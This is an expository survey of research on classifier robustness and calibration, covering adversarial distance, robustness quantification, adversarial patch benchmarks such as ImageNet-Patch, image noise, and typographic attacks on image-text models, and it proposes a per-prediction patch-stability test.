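Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, came closer to the design a patch study would need. For each test image, they searched for the faintest change across the whole image that altered the predicted label. They sorted the images by the size of this change into ten equal groups and compared accuracy with average confidence in each group. The networks were 91.4% accurate on CIFAR-10, 79.2% on CIFAR-100 and 77.7% on ImageNet.

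On all three datasets, accuracy was higher in the groups of images that were harder to attack. Confidence was also higher in those groups, but it exceeded accuracy in every group. The gap was generally largest among the easily attacked images, while the hardest images to attack had a calibration error close to zero. The main exception was the most easily attacked tenth of ImageNet, where the network was relatively well calibrated. Qin and colleagues suspect that the larger training set reduced overfitting.

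Each network was also trained five times. Confidence varied more between the five versions on images that were easy to attack, so those predictions depended partly on chance events in training.

These results support the inference for faint changes, but they don't separate stability from confidence, because the groups differed in both. A network might be most overconfident at medium confidence, and easily attacked images might be the ones it classifies with medium confidence.

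Bennette and colleagues dealt with this problem by comparing images with similar confidence. They measured the average pixel change needed to alter each prediction and fitted a curve showing the change to expect at each level of confidence. An image's adversarial distance is then

adversarial distance = change needed − change expected at that confidence

A strongly negative value means the prediction was easier to overturn than expected from its confidence. The researchers checked the true labels of the 50 images with the lowest values and divided the number of errors by the number expected from the confidences. For ten predictions at 90% confidence, one error is expected, so four errors would give a ratio of 4.

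The tests covered cats and dogs, faces, and footwear, using only predictions of one class with more than 65% confidence. Each search was repeated 1,000 times on random sets of 2,000 images. On cats and dogs, the first 20 images the method chose contained about four times as many errors as expected, and all 50 contained more than twice as many. Random choice and three other search methods found almost exactly the expected number.

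This is the best evidence here that instability helps predict errors beyond what confidence shows, since the random search sampled predictions with similar confidence and found fewer errors. But the setting was favourable, because the classifiers had only two classes and the researchers had built in the errors by leaving out black cats, testing a face classifier trained in colour on grey pictures, and overtraining the footwear classifier. The ratio also fell as the search went on, so the signal was strongest for the few most unstable images. Even with a ratio of 4, most of the flagged predictions can be correct. For example, if their average confidence were 95%, only 20% of them would be wrong.

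Many of the errors this search found involved dogs with light fur, the same kind of error as with the imagined white dog. A faint change across the whole picture can therefore alter a prediction that a grey square leaves unchanged.

### Worst cases and accidents

Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, object to using the nearest adversarial example as a general measure of robustness. Its distance depends on a single worst direction, but an accident such as sensor noise can go in any direction. They propose measuring the chance that the prediction stays the same:

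robustness = 1 − P( f(x + x′) ≠ f(x) )

Here f gives the predicted label, and x′ is a random disturbance drawn from a distribution that an expert considers realistic for that input. One prediction might change only in a very small region near the input, while another changes in a large region farther away. The first looks worse if we judge by the nearest adversarial example, but a random disturbance may be equally likely to change either.

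The researchers compared the two measures on iris flowers, radar signals and forecasts of fog at Graz airport. They drew 10,000 random disturbances for each flower and radar signal. For the fog forecasts, they took the likely errors from an ensemble of ten weather estimates. The two measures ranked the predictions differently, and how closely they agreed depended on the assumed size of the disturbance.

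The objection applies directly to patches. Suppose a 10-pixel patch changes prediction A at one position out of thousands. No 10-pixel patch changes prediction B, but a 20-pixel patch changes it at half of all positions. A is less stable if stability is measured by the smallest patch that changes the prediction, but a randomly placed 20-pixel patch might be far more likely to change B.

A measure can be poor at predicting whether accidental changes to an image will alter its label and still be good at finding incorrect predictions. Scher and Trügler deliberately ignore whether the original prediction is correct, so their results don't conflict with those of Qin and Bennette. To test for accidental changes, a tester can place a patch at random positions and measure how often the label changes. Scher and Trügler warn that random sampling becomes impractical for inputs with many features, but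 for a patch with a fixed pattern, only the two coordinates of its position vary.

### Disturbing the model instead of the image

A prediction can also be wrong because the model learned from too little data, or from data unlike the cases it must now classify. Robustness quantification, which Detavernier and De Bock introduced in 2025, therefore perturbs the model rather than the input. It measures how much the model could have differed without changing the prediction.

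The original version needs a generative classifier, which learns a probability p(c, f) for every combination of a class c and a set of features f. The method mixes this learned distribution with an arbitrary one, q:

(1 − ε) × p + ε × q

The robustness of the prediction is the smallest ε at which some choice of q changes it. The most damaging q puts all its probability on the runner-up class with exactly these features. If Δ is the difference in probability between the top class and the runner-up, the two are level when ε = (1 − ε)Δ, so

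robustness = Δ / (1 + Δ)

With probabilities of 0.06 and 0.02, Δ is 0.04 and the robustness is 0.038. Robustness also depends on how common the features are. If the features were a hundred times rarer, the classifier would be just as confident, but the robustness would be 0.0004.

A "local" version applies the same mixing to the separate parts of the model, such as the probability of each feature within each class. It usually works better, but each type of model needs its own calculation.

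Researchers use an accuracy-rejection curve to check whether such a measure identifies wrong predictions. They sort the predictions from least to most robust, reject them in that order, and calculate the accuracy of the rest after each rejection. Suppose a classifier makes ten predictions and eight are correct. If one of the two least robust predictions is wrong, rejecting both leaves seven correct out of eight, and accuracy rises from 80% to 87.5%. Rejecting two at random would leave accuracy at 80% on average.

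The area under the curve is the average accuracy over all rejection rates. If the errors in this example are the least robust and the fourth least robust predictions, the area is 0.94. Even a perfect ranking would give only 0.97, because the curve starts at 80% under any ranking. Areas are therefore comparable only between rankings of the same predictions.

Detavernier and De Bock (2026), in *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification*, compared two robustness measures with six uncertainty measures on 14 tabular datasets, such as medical and credit records. They used naive Bayes, which treats features as independent within each class, and generative forests, which combine many decision trees. In one test, they trained naive Bayes on only 50 examples and corrupted each feature value with a probability of 20%. The averages below come from the paper's results for individual datasets.

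| Classifier | Local robustness ranked best | Average area, local robustness | Average area, confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 6 of 14 datasets | 0.887 | 0.893 |
| Generative forest | 7 of 14 datasets | 0.896 | 0.847 |
| Naive Bayes, scarce and noisy data | 9 of 14 datasets | 0.842 | 0.829 |

For naive Bayes with ordinary training data, local robustness ranked first more often than any other measure, but its average was slightly lower than that of plain confidence, and it lost by a wide margin on a few datasets. Its advantage was clearer for generative forests. It was also clearer with poor training data, which fits the idea behind the method.

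Confidence was a particularly poor guide to whether generative forests' predictions were correct. In *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests*, Detavernier and De Bock (2026) measured robustness by disturbing the model in three ways, using 11 datasets. When they rejected the least confident 25% of the forests' predictions, accuracy on the rest was about 85.3%. When they rejected 90%, it fell to 81.4%, so the most confident predictions were less accurate than the others. When they rejected the least robust predictions instead, accuracy rose from about 86% to between 90.2% and 90.5% over the same range. An uncertainty measure that requires retraining the classifier on resampled data reached 91.7%. The researchers do not name a best measure because the ranking changed with the model and the rejection rate.

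In *Robustness and uncertainty*, Detavernier and De Bock (2025) also combined the robustness and uncertainty rankings in a weighted average, choosing the weight on the training data. The combined ranking usually came first or close to first. On a set of solar flare records, for example, the area was 0.860 for uncertainty, 0.869 for robustness and 0.884 for the combination.

These methods don't yet apply to image classifiers. The mixing formula rates every photograph as having almost no robustness, because the probability of one exact set of pixels is practically zero. The local version would need new calculations for deep networks, and Detavernier and De Bock leave those to future work.

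Lassance and De Bock (2026), in *Robustness Quantification for Discriminative Models*, avoid this problem by limiting how far the disturbed model may change the odds between any two events. Their measure works for any classifier that gives class probabilities, including the usual image networks. If p₁ and p₂ are the two highest confidences, then

robustness = (p₁ − p₂) / p₁

The prediction changes once the disturbance shifts the odds between the two classes by a factor of p₁/p₂, and the formula rescales this factor to between 0 and 1. Confidences of 0.40 and 0.38 give a value of 0.05, while 0.97 and 0.01 give 0.99.

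Lassance and De Bock tested the measure on 15 tabular datasets with four kinds of tree-based model. In the accuracy-rejection curves they show, rejecting predictions with low robustness raised the accuracy of the rest. They also used the measure to choose between two models for each input, and one rule for doing so beat the single best model on 11 of the 15 datasets, although often by a tiny margin.

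For an image classifier with softmax, however, this measure ranks predictions exactly as the clean margin does, because p₁/p₂ equals exp(margin) and the robustness is therefore 1 − exp(−margin). With only two classes, plain confidence also gives the same ranking. Lassance and De Bock warn that their measure may favour overconfident predictions and recommend calibrating the model first. Calibrating by temperature scaling would change the values but not the ranking, because it divides every margin by the same number. A patch test runs the classifier on altered images, so it can reveal differences between predictions that have the same clean margin.

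### The missing test with patches

No published study appears to have tested whether predictions that stay stable under optimised patches are more often correct. Such a test would rank images by the confidence drop that a patch causes and then check which of the original predictions were wrong.

PatchMap comes close to testing whether stable predictions are more often correct, but its success rates exclude images that the classifier gets wrong without a patch, and the confidence drop that Kimhi and colleagues use is measured for the true class. If a classifier labels a dog "wolf" and gives "dog" only 10% confidence, confidence in "dog" can't drop by more than 10 percentage points, so the wrong prediction looks stable even if a patch can easily change it. A test needs to measure the drop in confidence for the predicted class and include wrong predictions.

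The tester also has to count how often the predicted label changes, not how often it is wrong. Counting wrong labels would automatically put all the original errors in the least stable group.

The patch must also be weak enough for some predictions to survive. If it overturns every label, the tester can't rank the predictions. This can easily happen, as it did with Karmon and colleagues' unrestricted universal patches. A patch that overturns no labels is equally useless. One that overturns half of them still sorts the predictions into only two groups, so it can't distinguish a prediction that barely survived from one that was far from changing.

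Several graded measures would avoid this:

- **Smallest successful patch.** The tester runs the same search with patches of, say, 5, 10, 20 and 40 pixels and records the first size that changes the label. This is the closest equivalent to the distances that Qin and Bennette used. Every image needs the same search budget.
- **Share of positions.** The tester moves one finished patch over a grid and records how often the label changes.
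- **Margin loss.** The tester records how much of the predicted class's lead a fixed patch removes, which still varies when every label changes. The search should run for a fixed number of steps, because stopping at a set confidence would make the results artificially similar.

Whichever measure the tester chooses, the patch adds information only if that measure's accuracy-rejection curve is better than the curve for confidence alone. Bennette's correction would also work here. The tester would fit the patch size expected at each confidence level, then check whether predictions that fail at smaller sizes than expected are wrong more often. Repeating the ranking with a plain grey square would show whether the optimised pattern is needed.

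The study would also need many images. With 1,000 images and 80% accuracy, the stable and unstable halves would typically differ in accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points by chance, so a real difference of 5 points would be hard to confirm. With 10,000 images, the chance difference would fall to about 0.8 points.

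## How the test differs from accuracy and robustness benchmarks

Accuracy is the share of a test set that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it labels correctly when every image carries a standard attack, such as a ready-made patch. Both are averages over many images, while a patch test can examine a single prediction. In the table, f(x) and f(x′) are the predicted labels for the clean and attacked images, and y is the true label.

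| | Accuracy | Robust accuracy | Patch test on one prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How often is the model right? | How often does it stay right under this attack? | How does this prediction react to changes in part of the image? |
| Unit | A test set | A test set and an attack | One image, with a set of patches and locations |
| Formula | Images with f(x) = y ÷ all images | Images with f(x′) = y ÷ all images | Trials with f(x′) = f(x) ÷ all trials |
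| True labels | Needed | Needed | Not needed |
| Decision | Which model to use on ordinary images | Which model to use where attacks are likely | Whether a person should check this prediction |

The decision in the last column is the hardest to support because no published study appears to have tested whether predictions that withstand patches are more often correct.

### Two models with the same average

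Suppose two models label the same 100 clean images correctly, and a tester pastes one patch at ten locations on each image. Model A fails at all ten locations on 40 images and at none on the other 60. Model B fails at four of the ten locations on every image. Each model fails in 400 of the 1,000 trials, so the patch has a 40% success rate at random locations against both models.

| | Model A | Model B |
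|---|---|---|
| Correct with the patch at a random location | 60% | 60% |
| Images correct at every location | 60 | 0 |
| Images correct at most locations | 60 | 100 |

If an attacker can choose the location, model A still gets 60 images right and model B gets none. But if the sticker appears in a different place in each of ten photographs and the user takes the most common label, model B gets every image right, because six of its ten labels are correct, while model A still gets 40 images wrong.

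For model A, the patch test also shows which 60 predictions never change, without using any true labels. For model B, it gives the same result on every image, so it can't help a user decide which predictions to check. ResNet-50 seems closer to model B, since the PatchMap "Plate" patch fooled it on 39% of images at random locations and 84% at the worst locations.

A benchmark can include some of this information. *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations* (Stimberg, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2023) counts an image as correct only if the model labels it correctly under all three held-out alterations, such as a coloured pattern laid over the picture. If the same rule were applied to the ten patch locations, model A would score 60% and model B 0%. But the score wouldn't show which 60 images model A labels correctly at every location.

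### Which images count

Robust accuracy counts every test image, including those that the model gets wrong without a patch. An attack success rate usually counts only the clean-correct ones. If C is the clean accuracy, a the share of clean-correct images that the patch spoils, and b the share of the other images that it happens to correct, then

robust accuracy = C × (1 − a) + (1 − C) × b

Suppose the patch never corrects a mistake, so b is 0. A model with 90% clean accuracy and a 30% attack success rate then has a robust accuracy of 63%, while a model with 70% clean accuracy and a 15% attack success rate has 59.5%. The first model gives more correct labels under attack, even though the patch makes its correct predictions wrong at twice the rate. It would be the better model to use, but the second would be more useful for studying what makes predictions stable.

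Some papers define the success rate differently. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025), a study of attacks on image-text models, uses the relative loss of accuracy, (C − R)/C, where C is the accuracy without the attack and R is the accuracy under attack. This equals a, the share of correct predictions that the patch makes wrong, only if the patch corrects no mistakes. If C is 70%, a is 30% and the patch corrects 10% of mistakes (b), then R is 52% and the formula gives 26% instead of 30%.

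Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, tested networks that decide whether a picture shows a person. They report the share of all pictures of people that a network misses under attack, including those it misses without a patch. One network missed 65% with the patch, but the paper's training results show that it missed 31% without one. If both figures apply to the same pictures and the patch corrected no mistakes, the patch turned only about 49% of the correct predictions into misses. The gap between 65% and 49% may be smaller, because the paper gives this network a clean accuracy of 81% in one table and 94% in another.

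### ImageNet-Patch

*ImageNet-Patch*, by Maura Pintor and colleagues, provides ten ready-made patches for measuring robust accuracy. Each patch is 50 by 50 pixels and targets a different class, such as "banana", "sock" or "cellular phone". The researchers optimised each patch on three older networks at once (AlexNet, ResNet18 and SqueezeNet), using much the same method as for the toaster sticker.

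The search added up the log confidence in the target class over the three networks and 20 training images, each from a different class and none from the target class. It rotated the patch at random by up to 22.5 degrees and shifted it by up to 68 pixels from the centre along each axis. It went through the 20 images 5,000 times.

Pintor and colleagues built the benchmark by pasting each patch once into each of 5,000 other ImageNet pictures, with a new random rotation and shift every time. This gave 50,000 patched images. The limit on shifts keeps an unrotated patch at least 19 pixels from the edge, so the benchmark doesn't cover the corners where Karmon and colleagues put their patches. RobustBench, a public ranking of models under attack, uses the same 5,000 pictures, so results from the two are easy to compare.

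The researchers tested 127 ImageNet classifiers and gave detailed results for 15, in five groups of three. The table shows the lowest and highest figures in each group. The last column is the relative loss, (C − R)/C, calculated from the published accuracies.

| Group | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Target label given, share of all images | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used to make the patches | 56.2–69.7% | 9.4–28.9% | 25.6–61.0% | 59–84% |
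| Standard training | 69.6–73.7% | 41.2–54.1% | 1.7–10.6% | 27–41% |
| Trained on attacked images | 53.5–64.1% | 38.5–49.5% | 0.3–0.5% | 21–28% |
| Trained on altered images, such as blurred ones | 56.6–76.9% | 19.1–63.2% | 2.0–9.3% | 18–66% |
| Trained on much more data | 73.5–83.8% | 50.7–77.4% | 0.8–10.4% | 8–31% |

The targeted success rate greatly understates how much the patches reduce accuracy. MobileNet, a standard network, gave the target label to only 1.7% of the patched images, but its accuracy fell from 73.7% to 54.1%. Networks trained on attacked images almost never gave the target label, but they still lost 13 to 16 points of accuracy.

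A patch can also raise the target class's rank without making it the top label. GoogLeNet ranked the target first on 9.0% of the images and in the top ten on 48.2%. A class picked at random would be in the top ten about 1% of the time.

Models rank in largely the same order on patched images as on clean ones. Of the 12 networks not used to make the patches, the five most accurate on clean images are also the five most accurate on patched ones, in the same order. Across all 127 models, Pintor and colleagues found that clean accuracy predicted accuracy under random, unoptimised patches well. It predicted accuracy under optimised patches less closely, partly because networks trained on attacked images kept more of their accuracy than the trend implied.

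The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. One network trained on attacked images has a robust accuracy of 38.5%, below the 41.2% of the standard network Inception v3. But its relative loss of accuracy is 28%, compared with 41% for Inception v3, which has a much higher clean accuracy.

### Why the evaluation is approximate

Pintor and colleagues call their evaluation approximate because it uses patches made on other networks. Attacking the tested model directly would measure its robustness more accurately, but would require optimizing new patches for every model. They recommend the benchmark as a quick first check to pick out promising defences for fuller tests. They also note that the patches target only ten of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

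Their results suggest how large the error could be. ResNet18, one of the networks used to make the patches, and GoogLeNet, which wasn't, both have a clean accuracy of 69.7%. With the patches, accuracy falls to 28.9% for ResNet18 but only to 46.9% for GoogLeNet. The two networks differ in design, so the origin of the patches doesn't explain the whole gap, but GoogLeNet would probably do worse against patches made using GoogLeNet itself.

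Hu and colleagues tested adversarial patches on infrared images. Patches made on OpenAI's version of CLIP succeeded 94% to 100% of the time on that model, but averaged 31% to 51% across the tested versions of CLIP. Patches made on Meta's version averaged 13% to 28%. A model's place in a ranking can therefore depend on which network the tester used to make the patches.

The benchmark's averages leave out information about single images. Each image appears with ten patches, so a tester could count how many change its label, which would help separate models like A from models like B. The count would be rough because the patch and its location change together between trials.

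### Adding image noise

Kumar and Agarwal combined the ten *ImageNet-Patch* patches with three kinds of image noise. Gaussian noise shifts every pixel value slightly at random, shot noise imitates the random arrival of light at a camera sensor, and impulse noise turns scattered pixels very bright or dark. The researchers used 5,000 images from 100 ImageNet classes and kept the noise at a fixed strength. The table gives accuracy for five of their ten networks.

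| Network | Clean | Patch | Patch and Gaussian noise | Patch and shot noise | Patch and impulse noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 76.08% | 29.78% | 3.40% | 2.86% | 1.64% |
| VGG16 | 78.30% | 46.45% | 6.89% | 5.40% | 2.72% |
| ResNet-50 | 82.70% | 60.85% | 19.65% | 16.68% | 12.49% |
| ViT-B/16 | 85.10% | 82.68% | 68.23% | 64.88% | 62.84% |
| Swin-Tiny | 85.74% | 83.71% | 66.99% | 64.16% | 66.09% |

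The paper reports no accuracy for noise without a patch, so these figures can't show whether the patch and the noise strengthen each other's effects. The patches alone lower ResNet-50's accuracy by 22 points, and the patches with impulse noise lower it by 70. If the noise alone would have lowered it by 48 points, the two effects just add up.

The targeted success rates are better evidence that the noise strengthens the patches. On VGG16, the patches produced their target label on 11.74% of images without noise and on about 39% with any of the three kinds of noise. Noise alone should rarely make a network predict one particular class out of 1,000, so it probably weakens the evidence for the true class and lets the patch determine the prediction more often.

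Adding impulse noise to the patched images lowered ViT-B/16's accuracy by 20 points but raised the targeted success rate by only 5 points, from 0.71% to 5.70%. Most of the additional errors must therefore have a cause other than the patch shifting predictions to its target class.

Kumar and Agarwal also trained classifiers to detect patched images, and their results show how much an average depends on the choice of patches. One detector was 97.9% accurate on ImageNet pictures with the patch it was trained on, but averaged about 69% on the nine other patches. They warn that high accuracy on familiar patches can give a false sense of security.

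### Vision transformers and image-text classifiers

The two transformers in Kumar and Agarwal's tests, ViT-B/16 and Swin-Tiny, lost only 2 to 3 points of accuracy to the patches alone. Patches made for transformers do much more damage. Kazoom and colleagues report that 32-pixel patches trained against Swin-B/16, a larger relative of Swin-Tiny, produced the target label 99.30% of the time at the location highlighted by a heat map, 67.78% at the centre and 6.71% at random locations. Inconsistencies in their paper make the exact values doubtful, but small errors are unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

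Cools and colleagues attacked four fine-tuned vision transformers with patches 30% to 60% of the image size, and the share of people missed ranged from 40.04% to 99.97%. They report no control with a plain or random square, so some of the misses may have come from the patch hiding the person. They suggest that training on more varied data makes a network more resilient, since a network first trained on 21,000 classes missed fewer people than one trained on 1,000. But this compares only two networks, and the patch for the first had about 25% fewer training steps.

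The results reported in *STRAP-ViT* (Chattopadhyay, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) and *Filtered-ViT* (Khanal, Faid and Narayan, 2025) also can't be used to rank their defences, because the attacks were different. The *STRAP-ViT* defence looks for the parts of an image with unusual statistics inside the transformer and scrambles them. *STRAP-ViT* reports robust accuracy within 2 to 3 percentage points of clean accuracy under four existing patch attacks. *Filtered-ViT* reports 79.8% clean accuracy and 46.3% robust accuracy for its own defence, with four patches on each image, each covering 1% of it.

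Image-text classifiers such as CLIP label a picture by comparing it with short captions, one for each class. *X-Transfer Attacks* describes universal patches optimised on pools of 16, 32 and 64 such models and tested on nine others. The average relative loss of accuracy on ImageNet was 48.1%, 54.9% and 99.9%, respectively. The increase can't be attributed to the larger pools alone, because the optimisation also set the patch's size, and the researchers reduced the penalty on patch size each time they enlarged the pool.

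The same study tested two versions of CLIP trained to resist faint changes across the whole image. On ImageNet, faint universal changes reduced these models' accuracy by only 3.0% and 5.9%, but a patch reduced it by 99.9%. The patch again had no fixed size limit, so it may have covered much of the image.

Photographs containing misleading words test a classifier against a clearly small disturbance. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) reports that a version of CLIP designed for robustness labelled only 31.6% of such photographs correctly, fewer than ordinary CLIP did. Pintor and colleagues argue that researchers should test defences against several kinds of attack, because many defences work only against the kind they were built for.

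In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) took 1,162 photographs of objects next to a sticky note with an unrelated word on it, such as a clock with a note reading "taxi". For the control, they covered the word with the note's own colour, so any difference in accuracy comes from the writing, not the note. Each model had to choose between the object and the word. Across 99 image-text models, the writing lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points. One of OpenAI's CLIP models fell from 99.14% to 40.14%, which is worse than guessing. GPT-4o, a 2024 model that answers in text, fell only from 99.48% to 96.82%.

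Similar averages can also hide differences between images, as the sticky-note photographs show. Westerhoff and colleagues made a third version of each photograph by adding the word digitally. Averaged over the models that answer in text, accuracy was 72% with handwriting and 74% with digital words, and the researchers conclude that digital attacks closely match real ones. Yet the two versions gave different outcomes on 19% of the photographs. Digital words failed to fool a model on 38% of the photographs where handwriting had fooled it.

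### What averages add

A tester can state the sampling error of an average, which is how much the average would typically vary across different sets of images. For a robust accuracy near 50% measured on 5,000 images, the standard error is about 0.7 percentage points. Treating the 50,000 patched images in *ImageNet-Patch* as independent would give 0.2 points, which is too low for a model like A. If every image that fails with one patch also fails with the other nine, those nine trials add no information. Using only ten patches adds further error.

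Standard errors help show which differences between models deserve attention. In Kumar and Agarwal's tests with the patches alone, Swin-Tiny was 1.0 point more accurate than ViT-B/16. If the errors of the two figures are independent, their difference has a standard error of about 0.75 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance, unlike the 36-point gap between ViT-B/16 and VGG16.

Averaging across images also guards against reading too much into one image. Suppose a patch at a random location has a 40% chance of changing the label of any image. If a tester tries ten independent locations per image, the label will change at no more than one location for about 5% of the images, and at seven or more for another 5%. All the predictions are equally stable, but someone who saw only these two groups would call the first stable and the second fragile. To check for this, the tester can compare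 how much the number of label changes varies across images with how much it would vary by chance alone.

An average score depends on how categories are weighted. Stimberg and colleagues grouped ImageNet classes into 16 broad categories and found that a model that recognised every dog and nothing else would score almost 53%, so they gave each category equal weight.

### Choosing what to report

A company choosing a model for ordinary photographs mainly needs its clean accuracy on similar photographs. If the company expects attacks, it also needs each model's robust accuracy, preferably measured with patches made for that model. The patches should be tested at the worst location in each image if attackers can choose where to put a sticker, and at random locations if they can't. If the camera will see the same object from several positions, the company also needs attack success rates by distance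 and angle.

Researchers who compare defences should report clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the success rate on clean-correct images together. The first two measure how many correct labels a user would get, and the third measures how often the attack changes a correct label. Researchers should also state whether success means any wrong label or only the target label, since the result for MobileNet is a relative loss of 27% under the first definition and a success rate of 1.7% under the second.

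An engineer investigating why a camera misread a particular road sign needs the results for that image: the label and confidence with and without the patch, the share of locations where the patch changes the label, and the same figures for a plain square. An engineer who knew only that the model withstands patches on 60% of signs couldn't tell whether this sign is one of them.
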